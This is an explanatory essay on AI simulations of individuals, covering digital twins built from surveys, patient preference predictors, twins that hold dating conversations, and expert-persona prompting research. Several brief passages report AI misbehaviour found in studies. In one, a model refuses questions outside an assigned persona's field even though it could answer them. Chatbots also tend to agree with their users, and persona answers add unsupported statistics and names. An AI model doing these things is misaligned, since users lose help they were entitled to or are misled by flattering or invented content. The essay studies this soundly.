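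*Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) sorts the same records into three profiles covering the person's background, how they approach choices, and what they value. Both projects are based on the idea that a model may do better with well-organised evidence than with more of it. Earlier results on shortening the evidence were mixed. Summaries made the interview simulations only slightly worse, but lowered the score of the original twins in *Twin-2K-500* by about one and a half points. Someone simulating a mentor could easily try sorting her emails by how she makes decisions and what she cares about.

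*Synthetic Personalities* uses existing socio-economic surveys in which the same people answer questions over time about work, family and how they spend their days. Companies often hold similar records of their customers, so they could use those instead of paying for new interviews. But the designers of such surveys chose questions for their own purposes, and the answers may contain little about how a person makes decisions.

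Results on personality have not improved in every study. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) had models read people's writing and then fill in a personality questionnaire for them. Many models had a low average error because they gave answers close to the population's average or to their own default. The researchers therefore looked separately at people with unusually high or low scores, for whom such answers are wrong. They found convincing evidence of individual prediction only for some traits and models. GPT-4, now an old model, gave the best results, but even those were limited. Park and colleagues predicted personality better using interviews and surveys, perhaps because they had asked people about themselves at length.

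Claude Opus 5.5 seems to be the only model from late 2026 in any of these comparisons. Most of the discouraging results come from models a year or more older, so they may understate what a current chatbot can do with a good record of a person. But simulations with Claude Opus 5.5 still could not beat the average in the economic games, in which participants decided, for example, how much of a sum of money to keep and how much to give to a stranger. More information about the participants seemed to make the predictions worse. The correlation with participants' choices was 0.56 for simulations given only demographic facts, and between 0.45 and 0.50 for those given surveys, interviews or both. When participants were retested, the correlation with their own earlier choices was 0.90, so the choices were far from random.

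The simulations' choices were too close to the ones that would earn the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal the values people express, but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. One remedy they propose is to give the model records of what a person has done. The pharmacist's notebooks are such a record, but he can't use the same twenty decisions both to build and to test the simulation.

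## Simulated choices in medical, romantic and career decisions

In the best test so far, simulations matched about 73% of people's survey answers, but that is an average over many questions. On a single decision, such as whether a pharmacist will accept a drug company's job offer, the simulation is either right or wrong, and its reply looks equally confident in both cases. Researchers can ask someone how much they value job security and repeat the question two weeks later. The person's consistency then limits how accurate a simulation can be expected to be. Nobody can estimate that limit for the pharmacist's decision, because he will never face it again under the same conditions.

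More also depends on these decisions, and people who describe their values carefully in an interview may act differently when their own money is at stake. Someone might be asked in a questionnaire about "a job offer", but a real offer may come with a mortgage, a deadline and a move of two hundred miles. Even the list of alternatives can change a choice. In one of the studies by Peng and colleagues, adding an inferior option drew people towards the option it resembled. The digital twins did not show this effect, and they correctly predicted fewer than 60% of individual choices.

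He may also have no settled preference yet, since people sometimes work out what they want only while deciding. If the pharmacist will only find out what he wants when he visits the company, there is no preference for a simulation of him to match before then.

### Choosing for a patient who cannot choose

Hospitals had to predict what individual patients would choose long before anyone could ask a language model to do it. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped at home. The lack of oxygen severely damaged her brain, and six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial nutrition. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

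In many countries, whoever decides for a patient who can't decide for herself should use substituted judgement, which means choosing as she would have chosen if able. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this into a counterfactual question (what would she have decided?) and a moral claim (others ought to decide the same). A simulation can help only with the counterfactual question. Substituted judgement differs from the best-interests standard, which *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* describes as choosing what most promotes the patient's overall well-being. For example, a blood transfusion might be best for the health of a patient who would have refused it on religious grounds.

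Relatives usually have to judge what a patient would have chosen, and they are often wrong. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations and someone close to them predicted their answers. Across 2,595 pairs and 151 scenarios, the predictions were right 68% of the time. People chosen by the patient did no better than the legal next of kin. More surprisingly, discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't help either.

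As with the simulations, relatives' accuracy should be compared with the accuracy of guessing what most people want. The same three researchers made this comparison a year later in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007). They used opinion surveys to derive a single rule for all patients, which predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and doesn't want it otherwise. In the scenarios where they could apply the rule, it was right in 78.5% of cases and relatives were right in 78.4%. Both figures are higher than 68%, probably because these scenarios involved familiar situations such as comas. Relatives who had known the patient for years were therefore no more accurate overall than a rule that uses no information about the individual patient. They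 might do worse in real decisions, when they are under stress and have to understand the medical facts.

Relatives also tend to overestimate what they know. In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) studied 667 people aged 50 and over in Switzerland who lived with a partner or spouse taking part in the same survey. More than 80% felt that they knew their partner's wishes for the end of life rather well or very well, but only 35% to 81% gave the right answer, depending on the question. On three questions about medical treatment, they averaged 1.9 correct answers, while someone who always named the majority's choice would average about 2.2, based on the preferences reported in the study. Some of the shortfall may come from people who ticked "don't know" instead of guessing. People who felt more confident did predict better.

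### A predictor built from the patient's own words

If a rule about the general public predicts a patient's wishes as well as her husband does, a rule that also uses her characteristics might do better. Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed such a tool, the patient preference predictor, in 2014, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, a history and critique of these tools. It would use a large survey to estimate what a patient wants from characteristics such as age, education and religion. Critics objected that it would base S's treatment on what other young women want, when respecting her requires attention to her own values and reasons.

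Earp and colleagues designed the personalised patient preference predictor, or P4, to meet this objection. It would be a language model fine-tuned on text by or about the patient, such as emails, social media posts, health records and transcripts of conversations with doctors. Ideally, the patient would also have answered questions about treatment in advance, or chosen between pairs of imaginary treatments to show how she weighs length of life against comfort. The model would predict which treatment she would want, how much say she would give her family, and how sure she would be of both.

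The P4 is most attractive for a patient with unusual wishes who wrote a great deal but left no instructions. A survey-based predictor would probably get her wishes wrong because they differ from those of otherwise similar people, and her relatives might assume that she wants what they want. The P4 could also help someone who has no relatives, since the decision might otherwise be made without any personal information. Replying to their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) add that relatives might feel less alone with the decision. But they concede that the case for a P4 would be strongest if it made predictions substantially more accurate.

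Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, presents a dilemma for the P4. If the patient's writings contain evidence of what she would choose, the family and doctors should look at it directly, because fine-tuning mixes it into the model's parameters and loses the date, the occasion and whether she was joking. If the writings contain no such evidence, the model will still answer in her style, using what it learned about people in general. That would bring back the problem with the survey-based predictor, in a form that is harder to notice. Marchegiani therefore proposes a search program that finds the patient's relevant statements and shows them word for word, sorted into those for and against the treatment.

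The second half of the dilemma is convincing, and it describes the pharmacist's first simulation of Margit quite well. The first half is weaker, because the evidence about a patient may consist of a hundred small remarks that would mean little to a tired husband reading them one by one. The interview simulations by Park and colleagues predicted many answers that participants had never stated outright. Marchegiani's program searches by subject, so it could also miss revealing remarks about something else. A model can still cite the passages behind its prediction if they are in its prompt, which gives the family both the prediction and the evidence, but fine-tuning makes the evidence hard to recover.

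Other critics object that respecting a person requires understanding her reasons, and a model might reach the right answer without any understanding. Earp and colleagues reply that a family can respect a grandfather's refusal of treatment without knowing why he would refuse. This seems right when he stated the refusal himself. When a model has inferred it, his reasons are also the main way to check the inference, so they matter even to someone who cares only about accuracy.

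### Tests of medical prediction

Earp and colleagues were still working on a prototype of the P4 in April 2026, so the available tests are of simpler systems. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke and colleagues, 2025) used machine learning, but not a language model, to predict whether 1,811 Swiss people would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. The researchers tried demographic facts alone, then the kind of data found in health records, then richer information about a person's preferences. All three versions did better than the participants' partners, and the best was right 70.6% of the time. The participants came from the same long-running survey as the couples in *I Wish I Knew*, of whom 63% wanted resuscitation. If that share was similar in the larger group, always predicting "yes" would have been right about 63% of the time, and the personal information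 added perhaps seven or eight percentage points.

Language models have reached similar scores, but so far only on artificial patients. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues generated 50 patients from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Each patient made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, limits on health and cost. Given 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with 70.5% accuracy. With only five choices, its accuracy was 53%, close to chance.

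*Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), a follow-up on kidney transplants by the same researchers, gave 605 artificial patients more varied preferences. GPT-4 predicted 75.5% of choices after seeing one earlier choice by the same patient, and 80% after seeing five. Since one example was enough for most of that accuracy, much of it may come from preferences that nearly all patients share, such as wanting a kidney that works for longer. A statistical model produced every choice in this test by weighing three features of each kidney. Real patients are also influenced by fear and by what has happened to relatives, and they change their minds.

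It is hard to see how anyone could test these predictions decisively. Earp and colleagues point out that S cannot confirm a prediction, and never will if treatment stops and she dies. Even a patient who recovers might give a different answer from the one she would have given before her illness. Researchers can only approximate a decisive test, by asking healthy people about hypothetical cases or by comparing predictions with what patients said shortly before they lost the ability to decide.

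Designers also have to decide what counts as a correct prediction. A team that wanted to build a resuscitation predictor wrote on a BMJ blog that this quickly became difficult. They could train it to predict the instruction in a patient's file, the instruction she would have wanted there, or what she and her doctor would have agreed after talking it over. Many patients may care most about the last of these, but it depends on a conversation that never took place. The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* project now describes its system as a "patient co-pilot" that works through scenarios with people and records how their priorities shift. For patients who can still answer, this seems a better use of the technology than guessing their preferences.

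### AI twins that meet first

In dating and other kinds of social matching, the person being simulated is available to check the prediction. Some platforms already let users' digital twins talk to each other, and recommend that the users meet if the conversation goes well. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on first conversations between strangers.

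The researchers used an existing collection of 1,656 video calls, each at least 25 minutes long, after which people rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how much they liked their partner. They set aside 355 calls between 710 different people and built a twin of each person from that person's other calls, using a description with age, sex, education, personality scores and three excerpts of speech. The twins of each pair held four simulated conversations. The model behind the twins, Qwen3.8-27B, then answered the liking question for each person.

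The table shows how well different kinds of information predicted the average liking within a pair. The figures are rank correlations, so 1 would mean the predictions put the pairs in exactly the right order.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with the pair's real liking |
|---|---|
| Both people's questionnaires | 0.242 |
| Questionnaires and ratings from their other calls | 0.330 |
| The twins' conversation | 0.277 |
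| The conversation of twins trained and steered to sound like their owners | 0.094 |
| Another pair's simulated conversation | −0.038 |
| The real conversation, read by the same model | 0.321 |

The twins' conversations were nearly as informative to the model as the real ones. They also contained some information missing from the questionnaires and past ratings, but a simple statistical formula based on those records still predicted liking better than the twins alone.

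Making the twins sound more like their owners did not improve accuracy in the first round, which the researchers had planned in advance, and accuracy fell sharply in a later exploratory round. Many of the altered twins repeated whole sentences, so the results may reflect these particular methods more than imitation in general.

A user of such a platform wants to know whether *they* will like the other person, and the twins were much worse at predicting this than how well a pair would get on. In the 223 pairs where one person had liked the other more, the twins' ratings correctly showed which one in 53% to 54% of cases, which is consistent with guessing. Using only people's own average ratings of earlier partners gave the right answer in 56%. The twins also gave lower ratings than their owners, averaging about 4.4 compared with 6.0.

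Telling a twin how its owner usually rates people brought its ratings much closer to the owner's, but mostly because they stayed near the number it was given. When the researchers gave it someone else's past ratings, the correlation with the owner's ratings fell to almost zero. A separate formula worked better. It was fitted to other people's real calls and combined the twin's answers to seven questions with the owner's questionnaire and past ratings. The improvement was small and narrowly missed statistical significance in the main planned comparison. The formula's ability to predict who liked whom more still came from the owner's past ratings.

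A liking score can be split up much like Margit's questionnaire answers. If $y_{ij}$ is how much person $i$ likes person $j$, then

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + c_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

where $\mu$ is the average rating, $a_i$ is how readily $i$ likes people, $b_j$ is how much people in general like $j$, $c_{ij}$ is what is special to this pair, and $e_{ij}$ is noise. Someone's past ratings are evidence of $a_i$, and other people's ratings of the partner are evidence of $b_j$. Neither contains much about $c_{ij}$, which may depend on a joke that one of them makes and the other happens to enjoy. In speed dating, $c_{ij}$ matters most. Ye and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Joel, Eastwick and Finkel in which the largest share of the differences in desire was specific to the pair, and nothing people had reported about themselves beforehand could predict it.

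Simulating a meeting is an attempt to produce some of $c_{ij}$ in advance. The extra information in the twins' conversations is weak evidence that this can work, but it may not work for every kind of meeting. In a pilot with 1,030 pairs who had negotiated with each other, the model's assessments of the real negotiations had a correlation of 0.523 with how much people liked their partner, compared with 0.159 for its assessments of negotiations between twins. Liking a stranger after one video call is also very different from wanting a second date, and even more different from wanting to marry them.

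### A journal from a decision already made

Career decisions fall somewhere between these cases, because the person can report how things turned out, but only for the option they took. In Every's *Simulating One-way Door Decisions With AI* (2024), Dan Shipper, who runs the media company, describes using Claude to revisit a 2020 decision about whether he and his co-founder should raise money from investors. He gave Claude some of his journal entries from that time and asked it to find patterns, then to write a new entry as him about how he would feel if they raised $700,000. They did raise that amount.

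The simulated Shipper was excited but uneasy, and worried about pressure to hit certain metrics. Shipper found this strikingly similar to what he had written after raising the money, and says the simulation predicted exactly what happened. He felt a lot of pressure, gave up writing to run the business, and became less happy.

The match is less impressive than it seems, because the prediction was already in the old entries. Claude's summary of them listed a fear of having to hit metrics for investors, and the simulated entry repeated that fear in the first person. Shipper also knew the outcome when he picked the entries, wrote the prompts and judged the result, and he may have chosen this decision for the essay because it made a good example. Since he writes publicly about his company, Claude could also have learned something about the outcome in pre-training.

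Mixed feelings are also a safe guess for anyone who has just taken investors' money. Suppose a simulation that really captured Shipper would produce a matching entry 90% of the time, and a simulation of a typical nervous founder would do so 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a match multiplies the odds that the simulation captured him by the ratio of the two:

$$\frac{P(\text{match} \mid \text{captures Shipper})}{P(\text{match} \mid \text{typical founder})} = \frac{0.9}{0.8} = 1.125$$

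If the probability was 50% beforehand, the match raises it to 53%. A surprising prediction that came true, for example that he would stop writing within a year, would have been much better evidence.

Then Shipper asked for an entry about how he would have felt if they had raised no money. The simulated Shipper felt a "huge wave of relief". Shipper thinks Claude is right, and that the business would probably be in a similar or better position today. He felt some grief as he read the entry.

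No real entry exists to compare with this one, because he never made that choice. His agreement in 2024 is not a substitute, because he had lived with pressure from investors for years but never with the worries of a company running out of cash, and he admits that the money gave Every a useful cushion. Even if the first entry is accurate, that doesn't show that the second is. A simulation could describe the path he took quite accurately from fears he had already written down, and still be wrong about how long the relief would have lasted on the other path.

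The pharmacist could run a fairer version of this experiment. Before Friday, he could have a chatbot use his notes to write two diary entries for next spring, one in the new job and one on the wards, and then write the same two entries for a typical pharmacist without using his notes. He should save all four unread, since reading them might change how he feels. Next spring he could write his own entry and ask a friend which of the two saved entries for the path he took is closer to it. That would test whether his notes gave the chatbot any information particular to him. Repeating this with other decisions would still leave the entries for the paths he didn't take untested.

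### Ten scenarios at work

In *I tested an AI persona of myself*, Brett Musco tried something closer to the test on Margit's past decisions. Musco had Claude build a profile from several months of work messages, emails and documents, then asked it what Musco would do in ten scenarios. Musco reports that the answers mostly agreed, without giving a count, and found the disagreements more useful.

In one scenario, a colleague shares a promising but half-finished idea. Claude predicted that Musco would start with praise and then raise concerns. This is standard management advice and may well have come from the Assistant character. Musco actually prefers to fix the flaws by adding to the idea, without pointing them out. Musco had done this for years but only put it into words because the prediction was wrong.

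In another scenario, a colleague interrupts with a question. Claude predicted that Musco would turn it into a real discussion. Musco at first disagreed, expecting to give a quick answer and go back to work, but on reflection decided that Claude was right.

The records of Musco's behaviour may have been more accurate than Musco's self-image. But if Musco revises an answer after seeing the prediction, the simulation's score goes up whether the revision is an honest correction or a response to a persuasive suggestion. Writing down all ten answers before seeing any predictions would prevent this. Because colleagues interrupt people every week, Musco could also count what happens after the next twenty interruptions, which isn't possible with a one-time decision such as whether to move two hundred miles.

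## Why a person's likely choice is not yet advice

Suppose the pharmacist's simulation had passed every test he could think of, and he was sure that Margit would tell him to turn the job down. He would still have to decide whether to turn it down. If he did so because that was her verdict, without judging the reasons himself, he would be deferring to her. Deference is often sensible. His own patients defer to him when he tells them not to take two medicines together. But deferring to a simulation takes more assumptions, and they are easier to check as numbered premises:

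1. Margit judges such matters well.
2. The simulation reproduces her judgement.
3. The simulation knows enough about the pharmacist's situation.
4. What suits Margit's values suits his.
5. So he should do what the simulation recommends.

Premise 2 is doubtful, because earlier comparisons of people with their simulations give little reason to expect a close match from a one-paragraph description. The other premises would need checking even if the simulation were perfect.

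### Is Margit a good judge of job offers?

The pharmacist trusts Margit because he watched her run a ward for four years, but he never saw her choose between jobs. She has told an interviewer about two offers from industry, one of which she regretted refusing. She could be the best pharmacist in the region and still be no better than her neighbours at knowing when to leave a hospital. The gap between what a person is trusted for and what they are asked is often wider with famous people, because users know them for one achievement and then ask about something else.

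Even a person's success at a task may be weak evidence that they give good advice about it. Levari, Gilbert and Wilson tested this in *Tips From the Top* (2022), which the Association for Psychological Science summarises in *Experts Don’t Always Give Better Advice*. In one study, 100 advisers played six rounds of a game, making words from a board of letters, and wrote advice for later players. Another 2,085 people then played, some of them with advice from a randomly chosen adviser. The advice helped, but the best players' advice helped no more than anyone else's. A similar study with darts gave a similar result.

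The people who received the best players' advice nevertheless believed that it had helped them more, although they knew nothing about who wrote it. It contained more suggestions, and they apparently took that as a sign that it was better. Levari and colleagues think that skilled players may leave out the basics because they no longer have to think about them. The study used a word game, so it doesn't show that successful people give poor career advice. But a chatbot can produce a dozen suggestions in seconds, and a user could easily make the same mistake about a simulated expert.

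### The investor and the cook

Suppose a cook with no savings can borrow £20,000 to buy a share in a friend's restaurant. The share has a 40% chance of bringing in £70,000 and a 60% chance of bringing in nothing. The average return is £28,000, so the investment is good for anyone who can make many like it. The cook asks a simulation of a famously bold investor, and its answer is to buy the share. Assume that the investor is an excellent judge of restaurants and that the simulation copies this judgement exactly.

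If the investor made fifty unrelated investments of this kind, the chance of losing money overall would be about 5%. The cook can make only one, and there is a 60% chance that he will end up owing £20,000 with nothing to repay it. If he didn't mention his savings, premise 3 is false, because the advice was meant for someone who can absorb a loss. The real investor would probably have asked about his money before advising him.

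Suppose the cook adds that he has no savings. The simulation might still tell him to go ahead, and match what the investor would say, because the investor went bankrupt twice when young and rather enjoyed starting again. The cook, though, lies awake over an unpaid gas bill. The simulation now has all the facts it needs, but premise 4 is false, and more facts about the restaurant won't change that. Similarly, Margit has little patience for people who complain about pay. If the pharmacist cares more about money than she does, he could tell the chatbot everything about the contract and still get an answer that suits her better than him.

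### Choosing for oneself and advising someone else

A good adviser can allow for such differences. The investor might say, "I'd do it, but you shouldn't." Whether a simulation does so may depend on whether the user asks what the named person would do or what they would advise.

A doctor's own choice can differ from the doctor's advice. *Physicians recommend different treatments for patients than they would choose for themselves*, by Peter Ubel, Andrea Angott and Brian Zikmund-Fisher, reports a survey of American physicians (Medical Xpress, 2011). One treatment gave a better chance of surviving a fatal illness but could have unpleasant side effects. The researchers randomly assigned the doctors either to choose as if they were the patient or to make a recommendation. Doctors choosing for themselves were more likely than those making a recommendation to pick the treatment with the higher risk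 of death and fewer complications (MJA InSight+, 2011).

Surgeons show a smaller difference. In *Do Surgeons Treat Their Patients Like They Would Treat Themselves?*, they recommended surgery to patients in 44.2% of cases and chose it for themselves in 38.5%. It isn't obvious which answer a patient should prefer, because doctors may think more clearly about someone else's illness, or they may recommend whatever is easiest to defend.

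Philosophers draw a related distinction about what someone has reason to do. Tubert (2016), in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, compares two models that both imagine a fully rational version of the person. In the exemplar model, she has reason to do what her rational self would do in her place. In the advisor model, she has reason to do what her rational self would want her to do, given what she is actually like. In Tubert's example, a squash player has just lost badly and is furious. Her rational self would walk over and shake her opponent's hand. But if the actual player walked over, she would hit her opponent in the face with her racquet, so her rational self would advise her to leave the court and calm down.

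The distinction between what someone would do and what they would advise still applies to a mentor, who is a different person rather than a better version of the user. Margit might ring the drug company and bargain calmly for another week and more money. If the pharmacist knows that he gives in as soon as anyone sounds annoyed, copying her could leave him with a worse contract than the one he has been offered. If she remembered this about him, she might tell him to put his questions in an email. He can at least describe himself honestly to the chatbot and ask what she would advise someone like him to do.

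Tubert also explains which of a person's desires an adviser should accept. Some desires depend on other desires and on beliefs, and they give no reason to act if the belief is false. Someone who wants to drink from a glass because he thinks it holds gin has no reason to drink if it holds petrol. Similarly, if the pharmacist wants the job only because he thinks he could then afford a house, and houses near the company cost twice as much, a good adviser would correct him. Other desires don't depend on anything further, and the adviser should treat them as part of the circumstances. For example, a good adviser would accept that the pharmacist simply enjoys talking to patients, whether or not she enjoys it herself.

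### Following the verdict or weighing it

Even if all four premises were probably true, the pharmacist could either let the simulation's verdict replace his own judgement or treat it as one piece of evidence. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, draws a similar distinction between two views of experts. If an expert is an authority, the listener accepts her word and stops weighing his other reasons, though he still has them. He weighs what she says together with everything else he knows if she is an adviser.

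The main argument for treating experts as authorities comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, and Lackey calls it the Track Record Argument. Suppose Margit is right about jobs more often than the pharmacist is. He could do as well as she does only by following her every time. If he instead made up his own mind first and then gave her opinion some extra weight, he would make mistakes at his own higher rate whenever he still overruled her. Lackey also reports an illustration from experiments in which a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one 25%. Rats always predict green and are right 75% of the time. People predict green only about 75% of the time, so they are right in 62.5% of cases (0.75² + 0.25²).

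Raz's argument is about someone with a better record, and a simulation's record can be much worse than that of the person it copies. Assume that the pharmacist has only two options, stay or go. Let $m$ be the probability that Margit's real advice would be right for him, and $f$ the probability that the simulation gives the advice she would give. If the simulation's mismatches have nothing to do with whether her advice is good, the probability that the simulation is right is

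$$P = mf + (1-m)(1-f)$$

The second term covers the cases where Margit would have been wrong and the simulation predicts her choice incorrectly. Suppose $m$ is 0.8 and $f$ is 0.7, which is the share of her past decisions that the simulation matched in the pharmacist's test. Then $P$ is 0.62. If he would choose correctly 65% of the time on his own, he should follow the real Margit but not the simulation. Following the simulation would improve his chances only if it matched her more than 75% of the time.

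A source that is too unreliable to follow can still be worth weighing. If his errors and the simulation's are independent, agreement between them raises the probability that he is right from 65% to 75%, and disagreement lowers it to 53%, which would be a good reason to think again before Friday. But the errors probably aren't independent, since he wrote the description of Margit and chatbots tend to agree with their users. That makes agreement weaker evidence than this calculation suggests.

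Raz also assumes that no other relevant information is available. The pharmacist has plenty, including the terms of the contract and how he feels on a Monday morning. Lackey raises a further objection with the example of a churchgoer who regards her pastor as an authority on morals. He tells her that women are morally inferior to men. If his word replaces all her other evidence, she has no grounds for rejecting the claim. A user who gave a simulation the same authority would have no grounds for rejecting an answer that he should lie to his present employer about the offer. A simulation's answers can also include things that the real person would never have said.

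### Does an expert's name make the model more able?

Some users might not care whether a great investor would really say what the model says, as long as telling the model to be that investor makes it better at investing. Naming an expert in the prompt could lead the model to better answers, because in its pre-training data, text by an expert is more likely to continue with a correct answer than text by a random person.

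Basil, Shapiro and colleagues tested this in *Playing Pretend* (December 2025) by giving six models from OpenAI and Google two sets of hard multiple-choice questions. One set had 198 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which people with doctorates in the relevant field score about 65%. The other had 300 questions in engineering, law and chemistry, with ten options each. Of the twelve prompts they used, one had no persona, eight described a world-class expert in some field, and the other three described a layperson, a muddled young child, and a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese. Each model answered every question 25 times with each prompt, because models often give different answers to the same hard question.

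No expert persona reliably improved any model's score on the science questions, even when the field matched. On the other set of questions, five of the six models showed no significant gain from any expert persona, and the researchers found nine significant losses. The sixth model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gained modestly from five of the expert personas. Personas with little knowledge more often lowered scores, though the young child persona raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on the science questions by about ten percentage points. A few odd results are to be expected with so many comparisons.

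Gemini 2.5 Flash also tended to refuse questions outside its assigned field. When the prompt made it an expert in an unrelated subject, it declined to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 trials, usually saying it lacked the expertise. A refusal counts as a failure in a test, but it might be the most useful reply from a simulated adviser if Margit really knows nothing about stock options. However, the model could answer many of these questions without a persona, so a user who wanted the facts would miss information it could have given him.

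*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2024) had earlier reached a similar conclusion with models that are now very old. It tested 162 roles, including occupations and relationships such as mother and boss, on 2,410 factual questions with four families of open models. No role did significantly better than having no role. Accuracy rose a lot when the researchers picked the best role for each question afterwards, but some of that rise was probably luck, since at least one of 162 attempts at a multiple-choice question is likely to be right. Methods for picking the role in advance did little better than choosing at random.

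*Playing Pretend* used models that were already more than six months old when it appeared, and newer ones may behave differently. But expert names seem unlikely to become more useful as models improve, because the Assistant character already tries to answer correctly, which may leave little for an expert persona to add. Lennart Meincke, one of the Wharton researchers, told the school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, that people expected a lot from personas when language models first came out, but that personas matter less today. Meincke still finds them very useful for changing a reply's tone and presentation.

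Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, explain the mixed results of earlier research by finding that expert personas hurt on tasks that depend on knowledge from pre-training, but help with format, tone and other things that models learn in post-training. On a broad test of knowledge, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a short expert description and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, a small model correctly worked out the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice, but when the prompt made it a mathematics expert, it added 3 and 6 and got the answer wrong. The researchers suggest that the extra instructions may interfere with recall.

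### Why factual tests only partly apply to advice

Whether someone should accept a job offer depends on the person, unlike the answer to a chemistry question. The personas in these tests were also mostly generic. A "world-class physics expert" has no particular opinions, while people ask a simulation of Margit because her opinions differ from other people's. Advisers are also often most useful when they point out what else to consider, which nobody is looking for when they ask a chemistry question.

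The tests do apply to the factual parts of advice, such as how a pension transfers or how much notice an employee must give. A user who asks a simulation of his grandmother about mortgages may get worse information than the same model would otherwise give him, because a faithful simulation would leave out whatever she didn't know. He would do better to ask for the facts separately, without a persona.

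*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used questions closer to real advice. It put 1,140 open-ended questions to GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old model, with and without expert roles, and another model scored the answers from 1 to 5. The best method of choosing a role raised depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.92 but lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.55, so the overall averages were almost the same. Answers with a role scored slightly higher on the 850 questions that asked for advice (4.40 against 4.38), but lower on questions that asked for an explanation (4.32 against 4.44). Even the small advantage on advice could be due to the judging model giving higher scores to professional-sounding caution.

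Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, took real conversations in which users had assigned the chatbot a role and compared eight models' answers with and without that role. The role added expert depth for most of the models, but not for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one case, a user asked for code to predict sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries. The answer was generic without the role, but when the request included the words "as a data scientist", it also included a warning that the large amounts of fluid doctors usually give for sepsis can be dangerous after a brain injury.

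Alongside this gain, all eight models became worse at following explicit instructions, such as a word limit or a required phrase, by 17 to 30 percentage points. Ji and colleagues also looked at 321 answers in which one model, playing a role, made specific claims that nothing in the conversation supported. About a third of these claims were statistics and a quarter were names of people, institutions or other things. Across the models, the increase in such claims was small, and it disappeared when the researchers allowed for the greater length of the answers. But users still read more unsupported claims in the longer answers, and an expert's voice may make those claims easier to believe.

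### Considerations the user would miss

The warning about fluids suggests a better reason to ask a simulation, one that doesn't depend on the four premises. An answer from a particular viewpoint can include something the user would have missed, which he can then check for himself.

People sought advice from imagined versions of others long before chatbots. *Shoulder Advisors 101* (Sabien, 2021) describes imagined friends, teachers and fictional characters who comment on what a person is doing. Duncan Sabien, a former teacher at the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on reasoning, reports that many people found the idea useful long after learning it. By Sabien's account, such advisers have spotted flaws in projects, suggested kinder wording for difficult conversations and stopped a loss of temper.

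Sabien recommends choosing people who are easy to imagine and who differ from oneself. Sabien's parents were easy to imagine but not much use, because their outlook had already become part of Sabien's own. A gentle, charitable friend from school and the starship captain Jean-Luc Picard were more useful. A timid person might choose someone bold, and a reckless person might choose someone who worries about details. Deference requires an adviser whose values suit the user (premise 4), but an adviser whose values don't suit the user may help with finding new considerations.

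Taking a consideration from someone differs from deferring to them because the consideration matters just as much whoever raises it. Suppose the simulated Margit asks whether the pharmacist must repay his moving costs if the company lets him go within a year. That question matters even if the real Margit would never have asked it, and he can check his contract for the answer. "Margit would stay" gives him a reason only if the premises hold. Some remarks look like considerations but still depend on who made them. "I left once and regretted it within a month" counts only if it actually happened to Margit rather than being made up by the model.

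Even sound considerations can mislead if they all favour the same option. A simulation could list six true drawbacks of the drug company and leave out every advantage, and a user who checked all six would still be relying on the model's choice of what to mention. A second viewpoint would help, especially one chosen because it is likely to disagree. Sabien sometimes has an optimist and a naysayer each try to win the argument.

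The viewpoint may not need a real person's name. In Yao's experiment, an invented character's occupation was enough to produce most of the extra variety in opinions, so asking for the view of "a hospital pharmacist near retirement" might produce most of the same points as asking for Margit's. Using her name helps if the user also supplies things she actually said, or if the name reminds him of them.

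Imagined advisers have an advantage over a chatbot because they can come to mind unprompted, for example when someone is about to send an angry message. A user has to notice that he needs advice before he opens a chatbot. Sabien also recommends checking imagined advisers against the real people. In one example, Sabien tells a friend what the friend's imagined version thought the key point was, and the friend replies that another point matters much more. The evidence for all this is anecdotal. One reader of Sabien's essay liked the idea but wondered whether imagined advisers work any better than deliberate thinking.

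### Advice without a borrowed name

The pharmacist could also ask the chatbot for its own advice. *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), an exploratory note from the research organisation Forethought, proposes how a model should respond. Its draft instructions describe the model as a thoughtful adviser who leaves the decision to the user. The model should ask questions when it doesn't know enough, and give a recommendation when it does. If the user sees only two options, it should look for others. When a lot is at stake, it should ask whether the user is deciding too quickly or alone. It should say openly when it disagrees, and mark any point that goes beyond what the user asked.

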